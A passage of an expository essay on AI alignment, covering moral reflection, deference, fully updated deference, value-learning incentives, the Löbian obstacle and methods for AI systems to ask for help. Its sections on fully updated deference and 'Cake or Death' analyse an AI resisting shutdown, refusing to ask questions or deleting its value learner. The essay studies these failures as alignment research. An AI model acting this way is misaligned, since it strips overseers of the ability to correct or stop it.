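These proposals assume that reflection reaches a definite answer. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky argues that moral questions have answers in roughly the way that arithmetic does. In his example, three people find a pie that nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, and Yancy thinks each should get a third. According to Yudkowsky, "fair" in this simple case refers to a mathematical procedure, equal division, which gives each person a third whatever Zaire thinks. Fairness can't be found among the pie's atoms. Similarly, if a table holds a group of two apples and a group of three, the product of the two counts is 6, even though the number 6 can't be found on the table.

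Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that rightness must be something logical. If a stone tablet somewhere listed what was right, rewriting it would not make it right to kill babies, and neither would any other change to the physical world.

On this view, people who disagree about fairness may have different facts in mind, mean different things by the word, or have misapplied a principle they share. Suppose there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive. Someone with the right values might miscalculate what those values imply. They might conclude that equal division is still fair, although it would kill all three, when their own idea of equity implies drawing lots.

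The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012) that moral reasoning lacks the reliability of logic. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they needn't worry that another proof will establish the opposite, whereas people constantly overturn one moral argument with another. A person who heard the same arguments in a different order or mood might reach entirely different conclusions. For all we know, someone who reasons about fairness is moving at random from one conclusion to the next. Dai accepts that an algorithm could describe how people think about morality, but points out that the same is true of literary criticism.

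One commenter compared present moral thinking to the mathematics of the Pythagoreans, who had no rigorous definition of number and disagreed over whether irrational numbers existed. Later mathematicians still made the subject precise. Dai answered that moral reasoning might also become precise one day, but that nobody knows how to achieve this and it may be impossible. Researchers looking for a correct decision theory can at least expect it to be simple, which helps guide their search, but moral philosophers have no such guide if human values are complex. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky conceded that his moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes others share rather than deriving conclusions from axioms, but he maintained that some precise description of those reasons exists.

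Both could be right, because a process can depend on the order of arguments and still be computable. Suppose people would reject the self-spreading vaccine for good if they heard the comparison with forced injections first, but accept it for good if they heard about fluoride first. A simulation could give the correct result for each order, but "what would they conclude?" has no single answer until someone picks an order. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders. If 99% of them led to the same verdict, the adviser could reasonably treat the question as an unfinished calculation. If the orders split evenly between the two verdicts, people would still have to decide the question.

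So part of the dispute is about how often reflection converges, and neither side offers measurements. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for cases where it doesn't, since the AI would act only where extrapolated wishes converge. But if Dai's worry is correct for most important questions, an AI following the proposal would rarely be able to act.

### Philosophy as people do it

Carlsmith treats philosophy as a kind of generalisation beyond training. Philosophers take a concept that people apply easily in familiar cases and work out how it applies to strange ones. For example, they might define knowledge as justified true belief, then test the definition on someone whose justified belief is true only by luck. If intuition and definition conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. An AI faces much the same task in concept extrapolation, described earlier.

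Carlsmith suspects that in many such cases no extension of the concept is objectively correct, yet people still care a great deal which one an AI adopts. One example may be whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People want the answer to come from their own way of extending their values, which is probably complicated, particular to humans and poorly understood even by them. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy and avoids calling it "correct". Teaching this may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

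An agent may also reflect in the wrong way, and extra computing power cannot fix this, because even a perfect calculation would then give the wrong result. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Developers can grade an AI's forecasts by testing it on past events, but they have no comparable record of correct answers in ethics.

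Carlsmith also thinks people often exaggerate the problem. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and when it is unsure it can often ask. Many borderline questions matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life need not care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive. A slightly inhuman way of extending a concept may also be close enough in the cases that matter, just as "schmonesty" need not be dangerous.

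Manipulation is the exception that developers can't leave until later, because advanced AIs will be able to influence the people who work with them, including those who study how to make AI safe. Asking people may not help here, because a system that has already influenced their judgement has also influenced their answers.

### When calculation replaces asking

*Deference* means leaving a decision to a human, or asking one, instead of acting on one's own estimate. Suppose an act is worth 1 if it is what people want and −2 if it isn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.2, and the human always answers correctly. If $p$ is the agent's probability that the act is good, the expected values are

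$$\text{act}=p-2(1-p)=3p-2,\qquad \text{ask}=p-0.2$$

because an agent that asks will go ahead only if the answer is yes.

| Probability that the act is good | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 |

At 60% the agent asks. If it then thinks for longer and its probability rises to 95%, it acts without asking, because asking would now prevent a loss of 2 only one time in 20. The expected benefit of asking is then 0.1, half of the 0.2 that asking loses. The agent's decision changed only because it did more calculation; its values are the same, and nobody has given it new information or permission.

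If the 95% is accurate, this is the right decision. But suppose that only 70% of the acts the agent rates 95% likely to be good are actually good, perhaps because it has tested its method only on easier questions. Acting is then worth 0.1 on average, while asking is worth 0.5. The agent stops asking when it wrongly believes it has worked out the answer, so its reason to ask doesn't protect against errors it doesn't know it makes.

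Even at 60%, the agent might not ask. If a calculation would settle the question for certain and reduce the payoff by only 0.05, calculating first is worth $0.6-0.05=0.55$, while asking is worth 0.4. The human's knowledge gives the agent a reason to defer only if the agent can't get the same knowledge at a smaller loss.

### Fully updated deference

Stuart Russell and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) have proposed building AI systems that are uncertain about their goal. In an *assistance game*, the AI has to maximise a person's utility function but can learn about it only from evidence such as the person's behaviour. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that usually takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed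 instruction to go to the park would try to get past her, while one trying to learn what she wants would treat her behaviour as evidence and stay at home.

The hope is that such a system would also let people switch it off. Suppose an AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue was wrong and considers the other two possibilities equally likely. The table gives the value of each option, assuming that people would achieve 60% of the best result (an invented figure) if they switched the AI off and carried on without it.

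| Option | If people want red paperclips | If people want yellow staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make red paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make yellow staples | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Let people switch it off | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Resist, find out, then make the right one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the last row, the AI would let people switch it off. With 1,000 equally likely possibilities, it would do so even if people could achieve only slightly more than 0.1% of the best result. The last row represents Yudkowsky's objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. An AI that expects to learn what it needs has a reason to stay switched on until it has learned it, and then has no further reason to defer.

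An AI could safely resolve its uncertainty about its goal if it ended up with the right one. But suppose its designers mistakenly made it able to learn people's favourite colour and nothing else about what they valued. Once told "red", it would fill the universe with red paperclips. People could not stop it by pointing out that they knew something it didn't, because it would already have learned everything relevant to its goal.

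Making the AI permanently uncertain about the right goal doesn't solve the problem. If human behaviour revealed nothing about that goal, the AI would have no reason to think people would pursue it better than the AI could. If their behaviour does reveal the goal, the AI can learn it by watching them. Once the AI expects no more useful evidence, it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities as if that were a fixed goal.

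Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given every better goal zero probability, which they should never do. If they left out the true goal but included one that would give people 99.9% of the possible value, people would still be far better off than without the AI. Russell also argued that continuing to observe can have drawbacks, such as using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If observing could do harm, the AI should announce its plan and give people a chance to switch it off.

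Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It could foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also doubted that anyone knows how to write a learning rule that would end up close enough to human values. Even a perfect rule would not make an AI accept correction, although people would never need to correct it.

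The *CHAI* post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell assumes that the model couldn't go badly wrong, since his 99.9% figure measures error by how much value people lose. As the recommendation example showed, a small error in a goal may lose people almost none of that value or almost all of it.

Other defenders of the approach say that the objection is about the initial probabilities. If the AI initially gives the true goal some probability and reasons well, then once it is fully informed, it is right to refuse to be switched off. That is correct, but people want an off switch mainly in case one of those conditions fails. Uncertainty about values may still be useful for as long as people know things about their own wishes that AI systems can't easily work out, which could be a long time. It gives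 people good reason to expect a system to ask questions while it is still learning, but little reason to expect it to obey once it thinks it has finished.

Logical uncertainty can shorten this period. An AI whose goal is to do what people would want after long reflection may update by calculation alone, with no new evidence that an observer could notice. It may also decide that a person who objects today would agree after reflection. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay sets a strict limit on this kind of reasoning between people, saying that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. The essay doesn't apply the same limit to a powerful AI.

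### Why an agent might avoid learning its values

An agent that learns its values while it works already has some values, and these may give it a reason to stop learning. Soares describes a system that currently gives a high rating to a world full of happy-looking animatronic figures. The system predicts that further training would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer figures. If it can delete the part of itself that learns values, its current ratings may favour doing so.

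Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, works out when this happens, using an example called "Cake or Death". An agent gives equal probability to two moral theories, one that values baking cakes and one that values killing people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which theory is right. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people, because that has an expected value of $0.5\times3=1.5$, while baking a cake has an expected value of 0.5.

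Asking should be worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, since the agent would then do whatever is right. But if its designers make it judge its future actions by its current, divided values, it counts the cake as worth 0.5 and the three deaths as worth 1.5. Asking is then worth an average of 1, so the agent decides not to ask.

Correcting that mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its design changes its values only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, its values stay divided and it can still get 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If the choice were instead between baking three cakes and killing one person, it would have a strong incentive to ask, and might sacrifice a great deal to hear "cake".

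Armstrong's remedy is a rule called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every theory $u$ and every action $a$, the probability that the agent expects to give the theory after the action must equal the probability it gives the theory now:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(u\text{ is right}\mid a)\bigr]=P(u\text{ is right})$$

An agent that expects to hear "cake" must therefore already value only cakes. An agent can still learn from an answer it can't predict, which may move its probability from 50% to 0% or 100%.

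The rule needs one more condition. Suppose the agent can do one option three times (the easy one) and the other only once (the hard one), and will soon discover which is which. Someone reliable offers to tell it whether the right option is the easy one or the hard one. If it expects to hear "the hard one", it will refuse to listen, because it expects to get 1 if it listens and 1.5 if it doesn't. Refusing doesn't break the rule, since cake and death remain equally likely on average. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as "cake is the easy option".

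The strengthened rule removes the incentive in an ideal agent. An agent with limited computing power may not have worked out what it will later believe, so it can't adopt those beliefs now. It needs some other reason to trust the conclusions it will reach after more thought.

### Trusting a later self

The most demanding standard for trust would be proof. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand control to a later version of itself, which will also use $T$ but have more time to find proofs.

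1. To approve the later version, the agent wants to prove that any action the later version proves safe really is safe.
2. For each action $a$, it therefore has to prove in $T$ that "if $T$ proves $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the \$5 and \$10 notes, a system that can prove this can also prove that $a$ is safe.
4. If the agent succeeded for every action, $T$ would prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones.

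So if $T$ is reliable, the agent can't prove that its later self's proofs are reliable in general, even though both use the same system. Researchers at MIRI call this the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if $T$ is strong enough to prove that system reliable. But each successor would then have to use a weaker system than the one before. If there were ten systems, each able to prove only weaker ones reliable, an agent that started with the strongest could replace itself at most nine times.

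Probabilities offer a way round the obstacle, because an agent may have good reason to trust its later self without being able to prove that it is right. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors, the reasoners that no efficient trader can exploit, come to have two relevant properties. First, they expect no net change in their beliefs. If $f(n)$ is some later day, then as $n$ grows,

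$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr]$$

This resembles Armstrong's rule but applies to changes that come from thinking. Suppose the agent in the earlier example is 60% sure that its act is good and expects further thought to leave it either 95% or 10% sure. It must then assign a probability of about 59% to ending up 95% sure, since $0.59\times95+0.41\times10\approx60$.

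The other property is *self-trust*. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\phi\mid\mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\bigr)\gtrsim p$$

A logical inductor may currently assign a statement a low probability. But conditional on later assigning it more than 95%, the inductor already gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%. It treats the later probability as based on good reasons.

This trust has a sensible exception for statements such as "my later self will give this statement a probability below 50%". The present self can see in advance that this statement is false if the later probability is exactly 50%. The theorem allows for such cases by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one.

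Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, self-trust develops over a long series of questions and is not assured on any particular day. It also covers only beliefs, so a later self with excellent beliefs but a different goal would still be a bad successor. The guarantee can extend to values only if the goal is defined by a calculation, such as the outcome of an idealised reflection, because "reflection would approve this act" is then a logical statement like any other.

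Self-trust can also make an agent less willing to defer. When the agent is 60% sure, asking the human is worth 0.4. Suppose it instead thinks until it is either 95% sure and acts, or 10% sure and does nothing. It has a 0.59 chance of reaching 95%, where acting is worth 0.85, so its expected payoff is $0.59\times0.85$, or about 0.5. It will therefore prefer thinking to asking whenever thinking reduces the payoff by less than about 0.1. The people it would have asked have no theorem that justifies trusting its later self. They would also need to know that they would accept the reflection it is calculating as their own.

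## Recognising an unfamiliar case and acting with caution

An agent that weighs thinking against asking has already detected its own uncertainty, but many of the failures described so far involved systems that gave no sign of doubt. One proposal therefore focuses less on giving a system the right value for every new case and more on having it recognise such cases and act cautiously, by asking someone, stopping or doing something known to be safe. This builds on Armstrong's first step, detecting that a situation doesn't fit. Regret-based training needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing cases in advance, whereas a cautious system could encounter its first one in use.

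### The tank parable

AI researchers like to tell a story about a neural network trained to spot tanks. In Soares's version, someone photographed empty woods on a sunny day and woods with hidden tanks on a cloudy day. The network did very well, even on pictures the trainers had held back, but it failed on new ones because it had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The story is best read as a parable, since its details vary between tellings. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues have the network distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, while Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* puts the tanks in the sunshine and calls the story a fable. Taylor and colleagues also report a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a program to classify bugs on microscope slides. Different bugs had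 been prepared on different days, and the program learned to classify them by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

The parable illustrates *inductive ambiguity*, which occurs when the training examples fit several rules that disagree about new cases. Arbital distinguishes noticing an ambiguity from finding the exact boundary of one concept. A system that had already settled on brightness might show its user meaningless grey images and ask which ones counted as tanks. The user would reject them all, and the system would learn a more precise brightness threshold. It needs to notice that "tank" and "brightness" are both plausible, so that it can ask about a tank in different weather.

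### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a way to do this in 2008, which they called *knows what it knows* learning, or KWIK. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. List the hypotheses, each of which gives an answer for every possible case.
2. Drop every hypothesis that contradicts a training example.
3. When a new case arrives, answer it if all the remaining hypotheses agree.
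4. If they disagree, ask a person, then drop the hypotheses that were wrong.

Suppose every training picture of a tank had a cloudy sky and tracks in the mud, and every other training picture had neither. Three hypotheses fit this data: the user wants pictures with tanks, with clouds or with tracks.

| New picture | "Tank" | "Clouds" | "Tracks" | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank and tracks, cloudy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers yes |
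| Tank and tracks, sunny | Yes | No | Yes | Asks, hears "yes", drops "clouds" |
| No tank or tracks, cloudy | No | – | No | Answers no |
| Tracks but no tank, sunny | No | – | Yes | Asks, hears "no", drops "tracks" |
| Tank on a dry road, sunny | Yes | – | – | Answers yes |

The system makes no mistakes and asks twice. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a system that starts with 100 hypotheses will ask at most 99 times, however many pictures it sees. Guarantees of this kind are rare. *Conformal prediction*, another method that Taylor and colleagues discuss, gives a set of plausible answers that includes the right one about 95% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, about 50 sets would not include the right answer, which is too many if one error could be a disaster.

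A long list of hypotheses can stop the learner from generalising. Of the seven-bit rules of Mingard and colleagues, about $2\times10^{19}$ still fit after 64 examples. For any string the learner hasn't seen, exactly half of those rules give 0 and half give 1, so it has to ask. The answer eliminates half of the rules, but the rest are evenly split on the next string, so the learner ends up asking about all 64 remaining strings.

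A shorter list avoids this, but the guarantee holds only if one hypothesis on the list is right. If the user in the tank example wanted only *enemy* tanks, the system would follow the surviving hypothesis and confidently accept a friendly one. Taylor and colleagues report that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite lists. One variant tolerates some cases where no hypothesis is right, but the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Neural networks can represent far too many rules for either version.

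### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward function also leave ambiguities, because they think only of certain situations. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the system treats the written reward as evidence about what its designers want. It assumes that they chose a reward $\tilde R$ that produces good behaviour, by the standard of their true reward $R^*$, in the training environment:

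$$P(\tilde R\mid R^*)\propto\exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[R^*(\text{behaviour that }\tilde R\text{ produces in training})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

A higher $\beta$ means the designers are better at choosing. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible $R^*$ from $\tilde R$.

Their example is a robot that crosses terrain to reach a target. The designers think of dirt and grass but forget lava, which the training maps don't contain. Suppose the written reward gives each square of dirt a penalty of 1 and each square of lava a penalty of 0. One route crosses six squares of dirt, and the other crosses two of dirt and two of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally chooses the lava route, for a total penalty of 2 instead of 6. But any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written 0 is not evidence of the true penalty. If the true penalty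 per square of lava could be 0, 1 or 20, the total for the lava route could be 2, 4 or 42. A robot that compares the worst cases takes the dirt route, where the total is 6 whatever the penalty for lava.

The robot would also go round a bed of flowers, because the training maps contained no flowers either. It must also be able to tell lava from dirt. Later work tried to get more information from the designers. In 2018, Ellis Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate reward for each environment and had the system combine them, while Sören Mindermann and colleagues had the system choose informative questions to ask the designers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that this kind of Bayesian calculation becomes impractical in complex environments. Their method needs only a measure of how similar two situations are.

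### Asking a mentor before making permanent mistakes

That method belongs to a wider programme. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that systems will inevitably meet situations unlike their training, so they should detect them and act cautiously. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops might find a vase in the way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A robot run by a language model would know from human writing that people dislike broken vases, so the argument applies better to things nobody has written about. Constant human supervision would take too many people, and they might react too slowly. An AI supervisor could also misgeneralise. Plaut therefore wants the agent itself to call for help and do something safe until help arrives.

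Most theories of learning let an agent try everything and see what works. This fails if one untried action leads to permanent success and another to permanent ruin, since the agent can only guess which is which. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the agent a mentor who will show it what to do when asked. They also assume *local generalisation*. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be what the mentor would do there. Then for any two situations,

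$$\bigl|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some fixed number $L$. In other words, if two situations are similar, copying what the mentor did in one is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the other.

Even this isn't enough in general. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, the right action in each group reveals nothing about the others, and each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks the mentor only 100 times has to guess in at least 99% of the groups. It will make about 495,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor would have been safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero fails in the same way if the mentor's choices can be arbitrarily complicated.

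If the mentor's choices follow a pattern that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, a simple procedure works:

1. Learn a policy from the mentor's past answers, asking at random now and then to improve it.
2. In each new situation, see which action that policy recommends.
3. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor, asked because the case was unfamiliar, took the same action.
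4. If it is similar enough, take the action. Otherwise ask.

The learned policy makes few mistakes, and local generalisation ensures that each one does little harm. As the number of decisions grows, both the policy's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

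However, the guarantee improves very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation and the agent makes $T$ decisions, the upper limit on the share of decisions on which it asks for help shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million decisions is 3% for $n=1$, 53% for $n=10$ and 93% for $n=100$. With $n=100$, reducing it to 1% would take about $10^{404}$ decisions. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data would help a lot. They also note that the method requires a perfect measure of similarity, which nobody has.

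### Acting cautiously without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that cannot ask for help. In each case it can follow the policy it learned in training or *abstain*, which always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows how far each case is from its training, and the policy's reward changes only gradually with that distance. If extreme cases are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy in its first case can have an infinite expected loss.

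Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. The boundary's distance from those cases is the natural logarithm of the number of decisions, or about 13.8 for a million. The algorithm divides the space inside into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until doing so proves harmful there. If the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average shortfall compared with the best possible choices approaches zero.

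Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that this caution can forfeit reward. Suppose that, for any distance $r$, one case in $r$ lies further than $r$ from training. The agent then abstains in about 7% of a million cases, and it gives up as much as 72,000 units of reward if the policy would have worked there. If every case is far from training, no algorithm can guarantee good results, since the agent can't safely find out whether its policy works. In the model, a loss is also irreparable only relative to a fixed number of decisions, because a long enough future would make up for any loss. This doesn't hold for extinction, which no later reward could make up for.

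### Why the coin agent asked too late

These theorems assume that unfamiliar cases can be detected, but experiments show how hard that can be. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, taught simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they couldn't undo, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they ended up in one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent that ignores a misplaced coin ask a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, what to do next. They tried five rules for when to ask, all based on how undecided the first agent was between its possible moves.

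Asking helped under every rule, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall at the far end and nothing had happened. It rarely asked when it reached the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than any of the five rules, probably because some of the requests came early enough to be useful. A standard anomaly detector applied to the agent's internal state did about as well as asking at random.

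To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask for help. The first took the screen image as input, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal state, and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's internal state apparently didn't represent the coin, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no difference to the agent's estimates of reward. If training has taught an agent to disregard something, the agent can't notice when that thing is out of place.

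Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues in which the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when even its most likely move had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. Most of the more sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of a level whether to ask. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. But this relies on the wall being harmless, because if touching it killed the agent, many of its requests would come too late.

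The researchers trained their experts on the test levels, which developers usually can't do. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a more realistic version of the problem, in which the agent must learn when to hand over control without ever interacting with an expert during training.

### Language models that can stop

A language model is trained on text about far more than coins and walls, so it may have more of the information it needs to recognise a case it may handle badly. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and compared how often each model was right with the probability it gave its chosen answer. Models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, but their correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities than their wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. For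 example, a model that gave 90% to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but abstaining below 85% would prevent every error.

Plaut also reports an experiment by Vamshi Bonagiri and colleagues with 12 models acting as agents in 144 simulated tasks. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them that they *must* quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out negative consequences raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. So the models could recognise many of the risky situations but didn't stop by default. No prompt in the comparison mentioned safety without mentioning quitting, so a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well.

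Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *EARS* (2026) cites a finding that even strong reasoning models often answer questions they should decline. It also cites evidence that models have trouble identifying *why* they are uncertain, so they may seek the wrong kind of help. *AgentAbstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that use tools and may need to stop partway through a task. Unlike the 13 other benchmarks the paper lists, it pairs each task where an agent should stop with a similar one where it should continue. Without the second kind of task, an agent that always stopped would get a perfect score.

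All these methods need a system that reports its doubts honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide them, and intends caution to be part of the training that aligns a system rather than a way to detect a misaligned one. This training is meant to make the agent uncertain about its objective, as in an assistance game, so the problem of fully updated deference applies here too.

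### Most novelty doesn't matter

If it takes 30 yes-or-no features to describe a situation, there are over a billion possible combinations, so almost every situation is new in some way. Soares imagines a system that learned its values from labelled examples and asks about every gap in those examples. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether happy-looking human-shaped things need brains.

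Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or giving the system a model of its operators so that it can predict which questions they would care about. A commenter on Arbital's page thinks that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already make such predictions, and that the difficulty is getting it to act on them. Today's language models support this view, since any of them could rate brains as more important than breezes. But the system then relies on its own judgment of what matters to decide when to doubt that judgment. This should work for obvious omissions like the brains. It gives less protection when the system's values are subtly wrong, because a system that gives no weight to a feature has little reason to ask about it.

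### Waiting can do harm

In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining is always safe, but the adviser on the unfamiliar disease has no safe way to abstain. If cases double every three days, they will increase eightfold during a nine-day wait for the ministers to answer, and that could be worse than any of the policies under consideration. Stopping is also dangerous for a surgical robot halfway through an operation or a car on a level crossing.

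Plaut replies that an agent that abstains can switch to a fallback policy that people already know to be safe, instead of doing nothing, and that a supervisor can still decide to take a risk. This is a good answer for the car, which can pull over once it is clear of the tracks. But in an unprecedented emergency, there may be no fallback with a record of safety. The agent must then compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a mistake, with only poor estimates of both. The ministers can prepare for this by agreeing in advance on a temporary measure, such as closing schools for two weeks, which the adviser can recommend while they consider what else to do.

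### People may be unable to judge the case

Asking also assumes that somebody knows the answer. In the slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer compares a very advanced AI that asks people about its decisions to someone who asks their dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has never been abroad. It can show whether it wants dinner or the park first, but that doesn't help with the choice of country. Even after the move, it will understand little of what happened and nothing of the alternatives.

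The theorems don't avoid this difficulty. They guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, so if the mentor is guessing, the agent is in effect guessing too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that in settings where no mentor is safe almost all the time, it may be better not to use AI at all.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. An owner can learn that the dog hates heat and loves open spaces, and use this to compare the two countries. Similarly, people could tell an AI a lot about what they value without understanding its plan. The AI would then have to work out what those values imply for the plan, and people couldn't check whether it had done so correctly. Unlike the dog, people can also refuse any plan that nobody has managed to explain to them. This protects them from bad plans but also means losing good ones.

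### Disagreements that only a calculation reveals

Logical uncertainty creates a further difficulty. A KWIK learner requests the answer when its hypotheses disagree about a case, so it must know what each hypothesis implies. It can work this out in an instant for a picture, but for a plan it may first have to work out the plan's consequences.

Suppose the adviser is comparing two plans and knows that the ministers want either the fewest deaths or the fewest lost years of life. It has simulated the number of deaths under each plan but hasn't had time to simulate who dies, so it uses a rule of thumb from earlier diseases that each death means ten lost years of life.

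| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| Years lost, by the rule of thumb | 50,000 | 52,000 |
| Years lost, by the full simulation | 200,000 | 62,400 |

By the rule of thumb, both hypotheses favour plan A, so the adviser recommends it without asking. The full simulation would have shown that this disease kills mostly young people under plan A and mostly old people under plan B, so the hypotheses disagree sharply. The adviser had the right hypothesis on its list and all the simulation's code, but it failed to ask because it hadn't run the simulation in full.

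Measures of similarity have the same weakness. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray: if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm one. Such jumps are common in plans and programs. Two versions of a program may differ by one character and do completely different things, and a measure that placed them far apart would have to depend on what each program does. A plan can therefore resemble familiar ones and still have unprecedented results.

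The adviser could estimate the chance that its hypotheses disagree, and ask whenever that chance is too high. But as with its other estimates, it could check this one only on plans short enough to simulate. A stricter rule would treat an unfinished calculation as a reason for caution, and forbid the adviser to recommend a plan until it had worked out every consequence that matters under any of its hypotheses. This rule would have prevented the mistake with plan A. But if each full simulation takes an hour, comparing 1,000 plans one after another would take six weeks, while the disease kept spreading.
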